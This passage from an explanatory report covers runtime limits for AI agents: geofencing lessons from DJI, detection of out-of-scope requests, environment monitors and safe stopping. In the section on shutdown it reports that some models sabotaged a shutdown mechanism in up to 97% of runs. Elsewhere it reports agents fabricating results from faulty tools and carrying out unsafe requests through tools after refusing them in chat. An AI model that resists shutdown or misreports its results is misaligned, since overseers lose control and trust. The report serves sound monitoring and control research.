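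European regulators also favoured geofencing at first. A task force of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and three national authorities wanted it built into drones, according to EASA's *Study and Recommendations regarding Unmanned Aircraft System Geo-Limitations*. The task force proposed "hard-locked" and "soft-locked" limits, with a process for unlocking them for authorised operators. But in 2018 EASA replaced "geo-fencing" with "geo-awareness" in its draft rules. The agency explained that it preferred to give the operator full responsibility for staying out of restricted zones, in a passage that the trade site Unmanned Airspace quoted.

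DJI followed the regulators' approach, one region at a time:

- **January 2024:** DJI (2024) began replacing its own zones with official data in ten European countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom.
- **June 2024:** Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed.
- **January 2025:** the remaining EU countries received the update. In the United States, the change took effect on 13 January, with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
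- **November 2025:** DJI (2025) started to convert all its remaining no-fly zones worldwide, and said it would close its unlocking service in early 2026.

### DJI's reasons and the objections

In a statement defending the American change, DJI gave three main reasons. First, aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. Second, DJI's zones followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's map. Third, pilots could get immediate FAA approval through an automated system called LAANC, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI called such delays unacceptable for public safety agencies on lifesaving work, though it did not say how many flights it had delayed.

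DJI also claimed that the system had always been for education and never for enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with the same statement's description of no-fly zones that stayed locked until DJI issued a licence. The lock applied even to pilots who already had the FAA's approval and so did not need educating about the airspace.

Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, criticised the change in posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. He wrote that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety", and expected the change to have the greatest effect among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. DJI replied that the earlier change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk. Neither statement included figures. A fairer test would compare incidents in European countries that made the change in January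 2024 with incidents in those that made it a year later.

Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* pointed to a collision between a small DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires. The collision happened on 9 January 2025, four days before DJI removed geofencing, so the old system had failed to prevent it. The accident is better evidence of the danger of such collisions than of geofencing's ability to stop them.

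Engadget raised a further problem with drones under 250 grams, which DJI's geofence had covered. DJI presents Remote ID, a broadcast signal that works like a number plate, as one of the regulators' alternatives to geofencing, but the United States does not require it for hobbyists' drones of that weight. For these drones, the change removed the barrier without guaranteeing that the authorities could identify the pilot afterwards.

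### What the law requires

Under EU law, member states define geographical zones for drones and publish them in a common digital format. Manufacturers of several classes of drone must provide geo-awareness, which the EU's drone regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025) defines as detecting a potential breach of airspace limits and alerting the pilot. Operators must load the current data, and pilots must respect the zones. EASA's *Geo-Zones* tells pilots to check the zones before every flight.

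Geofencing remains optional in the EU, so a drone that warns its pilot and then flies into an airport's airspace can comply with the product rules, even though the flight is illegal. A manufacturer that adds geofencing must still provide the warning, and the automatic manoeuvre must work smoothly with the rest of the flight controls.

According to DJI, the FAA has never required geofencing and has relied instead on Remote ID, LAANC and training. The FAA does restrict airspace, and DJI reminded American pilots that they need FAA authorisation to fly in an enhanced warning zone, even if the app lets them fly there. The FAA has since proposed a framework for restricting drones over fixed sites, but it also concerns where people may fly.

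European authorities have renewed their interest in technical locks. Drone sightings closed airports in Munich, Copenhagen and Oslo in late 2025. The European Commission promised in its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) to assess future geofencing functions that could keep compliant drones from entering sensitive areas by accident. It also raised the possibility of extending geo-awareness to all drones above 100 grams.

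According to DroneXL (2026), a draft from EASA would go further by preventing drones with Remote ID from taking off until the pilot enters a valid operator registration number. This lock depends on who is flying rather than where. The first changes could take effect in mid-2028, but the full framework would not take effect before 2031.

American policy towards DJI has meanwhile focused on national security. In August 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed banning some models with laser scanners, thermal cameras or spraying systems (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). The proposal would not restore the geofence.

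### How geofences fail

A geofence with a wrong map can block lawful flights if a zone is too large. If a zone is missing or too small, the pilot gets no warning and may assume the flight is allowed. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* (2023) reported that differences between manufacturers' maps and the official restrictions had contributed to a number of airspace infringements by pilots who did not know they were in restricted airspace, but it gave no total. It advised pilots not to rely solely on the built-in map.

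From January 2026, DJI's class-labelled drones in Europe use only the zones that national authorities publish, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*. This removes one source of error, since the manufacturer no longer draws its own zones. But the CEN standard assumes that the data need no update during a flight, so a drone that meets only the standard may give no warning if the police close the airspace over a fire ten minutes after take-off.

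EASA's task force concluded that geographic limits could not be expected to prevent malevolent behaviour, and designed its recommendations for pilots who cross a boundary by mistake. Some users bypass the geofence, and others fly drones that never had one. The UK Civil Aviation Authority says that only some manufacturers include geo-awareness. The task force also advised against requiring owners to retrofit existing drones, and wanted to exempt model aircraft from the European requirement. It proposed that navigation and control parts sold for homebuilt drones meet the same requirements as finished products.

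DroneXL makes the same objection to the proposed take-off lock, arguing that a hostile operator will never register. This is a good reason not to present such locks as a defence against sabotage, but a weaker reason to reject them, because careless pilots can also bring down an aircraft. The EU had over two million registered drone operators by the end of 2024, according to the European Commission, so mistakes by even a small share of them could matter.

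### When the manufacturer sets the limit

DJI's geofence blocked flights in airspace over which DJI had no authority. The FAA could approve a flight in seconds, but its approval did not unlock the drone. DJI could have designed its drones to accept a digitally signed approval from the FAA, much as a merchant checks a signed mandate under AP2. Authorised flights could then have started without delay, while the geofence still blocked unauthorised ones. But every country would have had to issue approvals in a form the drone could read, which is harder than showing a warning.

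The refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose the shop buys it from a software company that built in the 100-euro cap. A customer is owed 140 euros and the shop's manager approves the payment, but only the software company can lift the cap, and it won't reply until Monday. Letting any employee dismiss the cap with a click would avoid the delay but remove most of the protection. Both problems are solved if the manager can override the cap and the gate checks that the approval came from the manager.

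Manufacturers should control some limits. Anthropic, for example, decides which security professionals may use Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Letting each customer remove those safeguards would make little sense, because a single customer has little reason to protect strangers from an attack. But a shop can set its own cap on refunds, since the cap mainly protects the shop, which knows its own policy and bears the loss.

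The same goes for the facts behind a rule. If the software company ships a fixed list of EU countries, the list will be wrong when another country joins, until someone updates it. The shop needs to know who is responsible for updating it. UK law requires drone operators to load current data into the geo-awareness system and makes it a criminal offence not to. Parrot, however, manages the map on its drones and updates it without any action by the user. So an operator can be responsible for checking data that someone else maintains.

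Operators were already legally responsible for their flights when DJI made its change, which it described as giving control back to them. The UK had reminded them of this responsibility in a safety notice in October 2023, three months before DJI switched to warnings there. The change kept their duties the same but removed a safeguard that had stopped some of them from breaching those duties by accident.

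A warning also needs a recipient who will act on it. A drone pilot who ignores one may lose a licence, be fined or damage an expensive aircraft. If the refund agent's cap were replaced by a warning that only the agent received, the warning would be no more than a natural-language limit, so the shop would have to send it to an employee instead.

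## Detecting out-of-scope requests and unfamiliar environments

Out-of-scope requests and unfamiliar environments both have to be detected while the agent runs, but the methods differ considerably. A drone can compare its position with a map, but a refund agent has to understand what a customer's message means to judge whether the request is within scope. The agent's environment may also differ from what its operator expects, for instance because it is connected to the wrong database or its tools have changed since the tests. Checking the database connection takes little more than comparing two identifiers.

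### From intent classifiers to topic filters

An **out-of-scope request** falls outside the job the operator set up the system to do, even if the model could answer it. For example, a customer might ask a refund agent for help with a tax return.

Chatbots had to deal with out-of-scope requests before they ran on language models. They relied on an intent classifier, a program that assigns each message to one entry in a fixed list, such as "check balance" or "report lost card". A plain classifier always picks an entry, so a message that fits none of them gets an irrelevant answer. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150 to measure how well classifiers recognise such messages. It contains 22,500 short queries for 150 intents, plus 1,200 that fit no intent, such as "how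 are my sports teams doing".

They compared three methods:

- Add a 151st class called "out of scope" and train it on examples.
- Flag a query if the classifier's probability for its best guess is below a threshold.
- Decide first whether the query is in scope, and only then choose an intent.

BERT, an early language model, correctly identified 96.9% of the in-scope intents with the first method but caught only 40.3% of the out-of-scope queries. With a threshold, it caught 52.3%. The best result for any classifier was 66.0%, which took 250 out-of-scope training examples instead of 100. Out-of-scope queries are hard to detect partly because they have nothing in common except being out of scope. People also struggled to write them, and about 31% of their attempts turned out to be in scope or otherwise unusable. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning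 Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

A **topic filter** uses a description of the permitted subject instead of a list of intents. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes one used by the help desk of a protein structure archive. Before the system searches its documents, a language model classifies each message as on-topic or off-topic. The filter allows questions about depositing a structure and blocks sales pitches and job applications.

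Messages are harder to classify as in or out of scope when they are close to the chatbot's subject. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested filters for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. The test set had 200 real queries, 46 of them off-topic. GPT-5.2, given a written prompt, classified 72% correctly, which is lower than the 77% a filter would have scored by letting every query through.

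Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and Lakara and colleagues also report the macro F1 score. For each class, on-topic and off-topic, F1 combines the share of queries assigned to the class that belong there with the share of the class's queries that were correctly identified. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores. Accepting every query gives a macro F1 of about 0.44, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45. A much smaller model reached 0.66 after training on 250 real queries and 250 invented off-topic ones. To make the invented queries realistic, one language model wrote them, a second classified queries as real or invented, and the first received the second's explanations as feedback.

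Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, so GPT-5.2 might have done better with a carefully edited one. Results from Uber suggest that the wording of the scope matters a great deal.

### Judging a request against a written scope

The simplest approach is to write the scope into the system prompt and let the agent's own model decline whatever falls outside it. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this with 21 agents, including a bank helper and an appointment scheduler. Each had a system prompt that listed what it should and should not answer. The plain out-of-scope questions came from a general knowledge exam. For the disguised ones, a language model rewrote the same questions to look like part of the agent's job. These are results for five commercial models in English:

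| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Of the two smaller models at the bottom, GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of in-scope requests, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every exam question when it should have refused. Adding a reminder after each user message to go back to the system prompt made models stricter, sometimes too strict. With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on the disguised questions rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but its acceptance rate on in-scope requests fell from 96.7% to 56.6%.

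The alternative is to use a separate judge. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. A language model checks every user message against a written scope before the agent sees it, and every reply before the user sees it. It outputs either "allow" or "block".

Pal and colleagues compared several ways of writing the scope, using a benchmark of about 2,000 messages for four kinds of agent. The hardest out-of-scope messages were sensible requests meant for a different agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

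| What the judge receives | Out-of-scope messages caught | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Only a list of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| The revised list and the forbidden list | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden requests performs badly because nobody can list everything outside the agent's job. Using it alongside the list of permitted requests caught a few more messages but more than doubled the number wrongly blocked. The 93.5% figure is probably slightly inflated, since Pal and colleagues revised the list after studying its mistakes on this benchmark.

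The choice of model also affected how many legitimate messages the judge blocked. The smallest model Uber tried, with 3 billion parameters, was the fastest but let through only 49 to 67% of legitimate messages. The model Uber deployed let through 99 to 100% in the same tests, with a typical delay of 95 milliseconds. Pal and colleagues also tried a model trained on examples from particular agents, the approach that worked best at JPMorgan, but it got worse when an agent's scope changed or a new agent was added. A trained filter therefore suits one stable product with plenty of real queries, while a written list is easier to maintain across many agents.

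Some messages are only partly in scope. The customer whose son cut his hand on the cracked jug sent a refund request and a possible injury claim in one message. In the benchmark, the judge blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a valid request with something out of scope or malicious. Pal and colleagues mostly count these blocks as correct. If blocking the valid part counts as an error, the share of wrong blocks rises from 3.6% to 17.1%. For the shop, neither blocking nor allowing the whole message is right, because the customer should get both a decision on her refund and a colleague's attention.

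A fixed list suits the refund agent because it does the same job every day. When an agent's task changes with each user, the judge that checks its tool calls must also be given the task. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tested judges on the tool calls of security-testing agents. Most judges caught almost no out-of-scope calls when given only a general policy, but caught 60 to 94% when also given the user's request.

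A good score on messages doesn't guarantee good behaviour with tools, either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models often refused an unsafe request in conversation but carried it out when they had a tool for it. In the worst cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The experiment used unsafe requests rather than merely off-topic ones, but a shop that tests its agent only in chat could similarly fail to notice that the agent uses its tools for off-topic requests.

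### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 200 of the refund agent's next 10,000 requests are out of scope. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 484 alarms are right, or about 39%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, with 2% as the share of requests that are out of scope:

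P(out of scope | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.39

The detector is good, but in-scope requests are 49 times as common as out-of-scope ones, so a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct ones. This problem is less visible in benchmarks because they contain a far larger share of out-of-scope messages than real traffic does. About half of the messages behind Pal and colleagues' main results should be blocked, and 96.3% of their best judge's blocks were correct. If only 2% of messages were out of scope, as at the shop, the rates in their table imply that only about 35% of the judge's blocks would be correct.

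Catching more out-of-scope requests would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector caught all 200 but still flagged 3% of the other requests, 40% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% instead, with everything else unchanged, would raise that share to 66%. Uber reports that its judge wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages in production.

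Larson and colleagues considered false alarms less serious than misses, because after a false alarm a chatbot can ask the user to try again. That is reasonable for a question about a bank balance, but if the refund agent turned away every flagged request, 294 customers with ordinary claims would get nothing. If it passed flagged requests to an employee instead, the employee would receive about 24 of every 500 requests, or 24 a day at 500 requests a day. That is manageable, but about 15 of them would be routine, and the employee may start approving them all without checking.

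The shop would also find it hard to learn how many out-of-scope requests the detector misses. Only 10 of the 9,516 unflagged requests are out of scope, so an employee reading them in random order would have to read about 865 on average to find one. Pal and colleagues warn that the share of blocked messages can't replace this review, because it doesn't show which blocks were correct.

### Checking declared facts

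The environment is easier to check where the operator has declared what it should be. An **ODD monitor** is a program that compares current conditions with the declared ones. For the refund agent, it could check these facts before every payment:

| Fact | Declared value | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The live order database | The server's identifier with the approved one |
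| Account | The refund agent's own account | The account on the credential with the approved one |
| Age of the data | Under one hour | The time of the last update with the current time |
| Tools | The versions that the shop tested | A digital fingerprint of each tool's definition with the stored one |

Such checks are exact, so they cause few false alarms, but they are also narrow. A server with "test" in its name may hold live data, so checking an identifier is safer than checking a name. Like a gate, the monitor is also only as reliable as the facts it receives.

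In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) describe how to arrive at the list of facts for physical systems, using a self-parking car as their example. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, trace the events that could cause it, and write each contributing condition as a measurable quantity with a unit and limits. Fog, for example, becomes visibility in metres.

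They then refine the limits with decision trees, which learn if-then rules from simulated drives. One rule allows speeds up to 43.79 km/h under certain light and fog conditions and excludes anything faster. Another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h under the same conditions if there is little rain. The rules contradict each other at 60 km/h in little rain, so somebody has to review learned limits before a monitor relies on them.

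Some declared conditions have no instrument to measure them. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that interpret images could detect such conditions for cars. They used photographs of 232 conditions, from worn road markings to sleet. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised the condition in 73% of the photographs. The researchers judged this too low for use on board, because a missed condition could let the system start where it shouldn't, but good enough for checking a route in advance with a person reviewing the results.

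### Unfamiliar is not the same as outside the ODD

A second kind of check, called **out-of-distribution detection**, needs no declared limits. It learns from past data what inputs usually look like and flags those that differ, and it often gives a different result from the first kind of check.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic sign detector for European roads to distinguish out-of-scope inputs, unfamiliar inputs and model errors. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the detector to recognise it. The detector can also fail on a sign that was common in its training data because it was poorly trained. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) had already argued that an input's unfamiliarity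 does not reliably predict whether a model will get it wrong.

The refund agent could meet every combination:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A customer in Lyon reports a broken jug in French | A customer in Brest reports one in Breton |
| **Outside the ODD** | A customer in Zurich reports one in German | A customer in Zurich reports one in Romansh |

A statistical test would flag the Breton and Romansh messages but miss the German one from Zurich. A check of the delivery address would flag both messages from Zurich and neither of the others. The agent may handle the Breton message well, since its model was trained on almost every kind of text. That breadth would also make the training data a poor standard for judging whether a request is unfamiliar, so the shop should compare new requests with those from the period when it tested and approved the agent.

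Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built both kinds of check for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The ODD monitor uses only the aircraft's position and attitude. The statistical monitor measures four properties of the picture, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejects values that were extremely rare in training. A third monitor examines the model's internal signals for evidence of a mistake.

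When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog or noise to the images, the position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect the change. But a statistical monitor trained on all 12,212 of their training images would have learned to treat many landings outside the ODD as normal, because only 64% of the images met the ODD's limits on position and attitude. They therefore removed the other images before training.

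### Learning the approved region from data

Declared limits usually treat each condition separately, which can allow combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose the shop's tests included refunds of 90 euros with fresh data and refunds of 5 euros with data 50 minutes old. Separate limits on amount and age would also allow a 90-euro refund with data 50 minutes old. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (January 2026) describes a method that instead learns the shape of the approved region from recorded examples.

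1. Engineers collect states in which they consider the system to be inside its ODD. Each state is a point, with one coordinate for each condition.
2. Every point *i* gets an affinity function αᵢ. It equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. For a new state *x*, a formula combines the affinities to all the points:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

4. The new state counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold with approved states that they held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future ones.
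5. If they also know some forbidden states, the software shrinks the nearby affinity functions until those states are safely outside.

If a new state has an affinity of 0.6 to one recorded state, 0.5 to another and almost none to the rest, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, the state would count as inside the domain. Because the value falls gradually, an operator can also set a warning zone, such as 0.75 to 0.85.

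The method can exclude an area in the middle of a region. In a test with data from an aircraft collision avoidance system, the researchers removed the data from one such area. The convex hull of the remaining points, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them, wrongly included 54.7% of the states in the removed area. The method included 4.2%, and this fell to 0.55% when it was given those states as forbidden examples.

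It is also conservative elsewhere. With a threshold meant to exclude 10% of approved states, it accepted only 59% of the test states inside the known ODD for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. Nearly all the states it accepted were inside the ODD.

The learned region covers conditions that are common in the data, even if operating in them is unsafe. If the refund agent has been paying fraudulent claims for months, the conditions of those claims will lie well inside the region. The method also needs conditions that engineers can express as numbers, so it would suit amounts, ages and error counts better than the content of a message.

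### Whether agents notice a changed environment

A capable agent might make some of these checks unnecessary by noticing problems itself. The evidence that agents can do this is stronger for obvious changes than for subtle ones.

Tools change often after deployment, as developers rename inputs or add functions. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) simulated such changes and found that they caused agents to make faulty calls. For the main model tested, an ordinary program that checked each call against the tool's current definition could have detected 20 of the 22 failures on one benchmark and all 45 on the other.

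A change is harder to spot if the tool still appears to work. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates loud faults, which produce an error message, from quiet ones, where the tool returns a well-formed but wrong value. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted the bad data on first contact, before any retry.

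An agent can notice a warning about a suspect tool result and still answer wrongly. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) attached warnings to such results. The agents became less confident and many mentioned the warning, but 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. By default, they gave a number anyway. When a short instruction allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2%. The instruction worked better for some models than others, and only enforcement by the harness was reliable for all of them.

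All these faults leave some trace in the data, but mistaking a live system for a test copy may leave none. Every tool works, every value is correct, and the records look the same because somebody copied the test database from the live one. The agent has no reason to doubt that it is in a test, and a statistical test would not flag the records as unfamiliar. The live server has a different identifier, though, so the simplest check in the monitor's table would catch the mistake.

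### How errors add up over a run

A check that is accurate on one step can still be a nuisance over a long task. If it raises a false alarm with probability *f* on each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is:

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, about 39% of harmless 50-step runs would stop at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Interrupting only 5% of them would require a rate of about 0.1%. A monitor that wrongly excludes 10% of approved states, like the one in the aircraft example, would interrupt more than 99% of them.

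Real steps are seldom independent. An unusual product name, for example, may trigger the alarm on every step that mentions it and never in other runs, so the false alarms cluster in fewer runs. In the extreme case where a run triggers an alarm on every step or on none, a 1% rate would affect only 1% of runs. The average is still half an alarm per run.

Interrupting a task can cause harm. Ünal and colleagues point out that a car that stops in dense traffic because of a false alarm is itself a hazard. A refund agent that stops partway through a case is less dangerous, but it can leave the customer waiting or the records inconsistent.

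Operators can reduce interruptions by running the less accurate checks only before consequential steps. If two of the refund agent's 50 steps are payments, a check with a 1% false alarm rate interrupts about 2% of harmless runs when it runs only before payments, compared with 39% when it runs at every step. The exact checks on the database and account can run at every step because they almost never raise a false alarm.

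Repetition also gives a detector more chances to catch a real problem. If a check detects a wrong environment only half the time, five independent checks would detect it about 97% of the time. But if the check misses the problem because of a fixed blind spot, repeating it doesn't help, and the agent may already have made a payment by the fifth check.

### Slow drift

Hodge and colleagues describe **covariate shift**, in which the mix of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. When the shift is gradual, each input looks much like the one before, so the change can't be detected from a single step.

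Suppose that 2% of the agent's 3,500 weekly refund requests, or 70, come from accounts less than a week old. No single request is suspicious, because a customer with a new account may have a valid claim. Now suppose the number grows by 5% a week, perhaps because word has spread that the agent approves refunds easily. If the shop compares each week only with the previous one, it sees 70 and then 73 or 74, an increase well within the normal variation of about 8. After half a year there would be about 249 such requests a week, and none of the weekly comparisons would have looked alarming.

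Comparing each week with the period when the shop approved the agent would reveal the change much earlier. After seven weeks the number would be about 98, which exceeds the original 70 by more than three times the normal variation. The shop therefore has to keep a fixed reference that the monitor can't update automatically.

Even comparing requests with a fixed reference won't detect a change in the correct answer. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the requests may look the same as before, but the agent's old answers will be wrong. Detecting this requires checking the agent's decisions against the current policy.

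A conversation can also drift out of scope. A customer might ask about a refund, then whether the broken jug was worth repairing, then how to glue ceramics, with each message following naturally from the last. Uber's judge reads one message at a time, and Pal and colleagues leave violations that develop over several messages to future work. An agent may also refuse less often once it has answered an out-of-scope question. Lei and colleagues let several models answer one disguised question and then tested them again. Llama 3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, had refused 99.6% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 68.9% of the disguised ones. After answering one disguised question, it refused 53.0% of the plain questions and 2.8% of the disguised ones.

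The written scope can drift as requests change. Uber first runs a new judge without letting it block anything, and adds legitimate requests that the written scope had missed. This is a sensible way to reduce wrong refusals, but the agent may not be the right one to handle a request just because it is frequent. If enough customers ask a refund agent about repairs, software that updates the scope from traffic alone would add repairs. Pal and colleagues require a person to review every change before it takes effect.

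## What an agent should do at the boundary

When a monitor detects that an agent is at the edge of its envelope, the agent has to do something about the work in progress. A self-driving car alerts its driver to take over and stops if the driver doesn't respond. An agent has more options than a car, but stopping halfway through a task can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting.

### Seven responses

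Simple gates either allow a tool call or deny it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a wider range, including pausing the agent, reducing its permissions and rolling back its actions, and specifies what the surrounding software must provide for each. With refusal at the mild end and shutdown at the severe end, the refund agent's options are:

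| Response | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | A gate that gives a reason, and a permitted alternative | The gate rejects a refund of 140 euros |
| Ask | Someone who can answer, a deadline and a saved copy of the call | An employee decides whether to pay the 140 euros |
| Continue with fewer permissions | Permissions that software can change during a task | The agent answers customers but cannot pay |
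| Pause | A saved state and a condition for resuming | The agent waits for the order database to come back |
| Undo | A record of each action and a way to reverse it | The agent removes a wrong note from an order |
| Hand over | A person with time, authority and a full account of the case | An employee takes over a possible injury claim |
| Shut down | Control from outside the agent, and a list of everything it has started | The shop revokes the payment key and cancels queued work |

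The order reflects how much of the agent's work each response interrupts, which is only a rough guide to safety. For example, undoing a correct refund can do more harm than a short pause.

Reducing an agent's permissions works only if every system that checks them receives the update. If the gate starts to block payments but the payment key stays valid, the agent can still make payments through any route that bypasses the gate.

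A shutdown has to cover more than the agent's own process. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent starts new activity. The shutdown controller has to disable that task first, then cancel running and pending work, switch off schedules and revoke access.

The controls also have to be outside the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down and gave away its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's. A stop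 command therefore needs authentication, like any other command.

### Why stopping can be unsafe

Suppose the refund agent sends a 60-euro refund for an order to the payment provider at 17:59, and the last employee goes home at 18:00, which puts the agent outside its ODD. The provider pays, but the harness stops the agent before it records the refund. The next morning, the agent finds no refund on the order and pays again. Letting it run for two more seconds to record the first refund would have been safer.

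A lost reply has the same effect. If the connection drops after the agent sends the payment request, it sees only a timeout, whether or not the provider has paid. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, writes this as:

O(paid) = O(not paid)

Here O is what the agent can observe. The agent must not repeat the request if the provider has paid, but the customer is still owed 60 euros if it has not. A better model can guess more accurately which is true, but reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice when the evidence is identical in both cases.

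Stopping also needs care on the road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braking in a straight line was unsafe because of the traffic behind it.

An agent therefore needs its own minimal risk condition, and the operator has to define it for each task. For the refund agent, it could be:

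- No payment or database change is running or waiting in a queue.
- Every completed payment is in the shop's records.
- Every payment with an unknown outcome is on a list, and its amount still counts towards the daily cap.
- The agent can no longer pay.
- An employee knows that the agent has stopped, and why.

The law provides little guidance on such definitions. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" but, as Perez notes, doesn't define that state. Of the 40 governance instruments in Perez's survey, seven contain binding duties to stop a system, and none fully specifies what must be preserved or when operation may resume.

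### How often agents recover

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a fault interrupts a change. It runs each task twice under otherwise identical conditions, once normally and once with a fault, to distinguish agents that cannot do the task from agents that cannot recover. The 12 test tasks include renewing a subscription, making a wire transfer and altering a database.

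One experiment tested what happens when a service carries out an agent's request but the confirmation is lost. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of runs when no confirmation was lost. When one was lost and the software repeated the call, only 21% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded ended correctly. Two-thirds of all runs with a lost confirmation produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

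The timing of the fault mattered a great deal. For four tasks that involve several changes, Sah and colleagues compared four ways of responding, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The figures are the share of otherwise successful runs that recovered:

| Response to the fault | Before any change | Halfway through | Done but unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an identifying key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
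| Consult the agent's own log of calls, then repeat | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then decide | 77% | 26% | 75% |

These results suggest that an operator who can choose when to pause an agent should pause it between changes. Checking first helped less when the agent was paused halfway through a change, because an agent can see a problem and still have no permitted way to repair it. In one task, a leftover lock file blocked every further change to a code repository. The agent's own log helped little, because it could not show whether the service had carried out an unconfirmed call.

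The key in the second row is an **idempotency key**, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. It had little effect in this table because a key for one call cannot repair a half-finished sequence of calls, and because many services ignored it. In the lost-confirmation experiment with all 12 tasks, keys brought recovery to 33%. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise the keys, recovery rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared.

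Wang obtained similar results with three other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that supported safe repeats and reported their effects reduced duplicates by 57 percentage points. After a temporary interruption, agents recovered in every matched comparison if they could resume the original call, and in none if they couldn't. Both experiments deliberately triggered these faults, so they don't measure how common the faults are. But they show that the payment provider's interface may matter more to the shop than the choice of model.

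### Undoing and compensating

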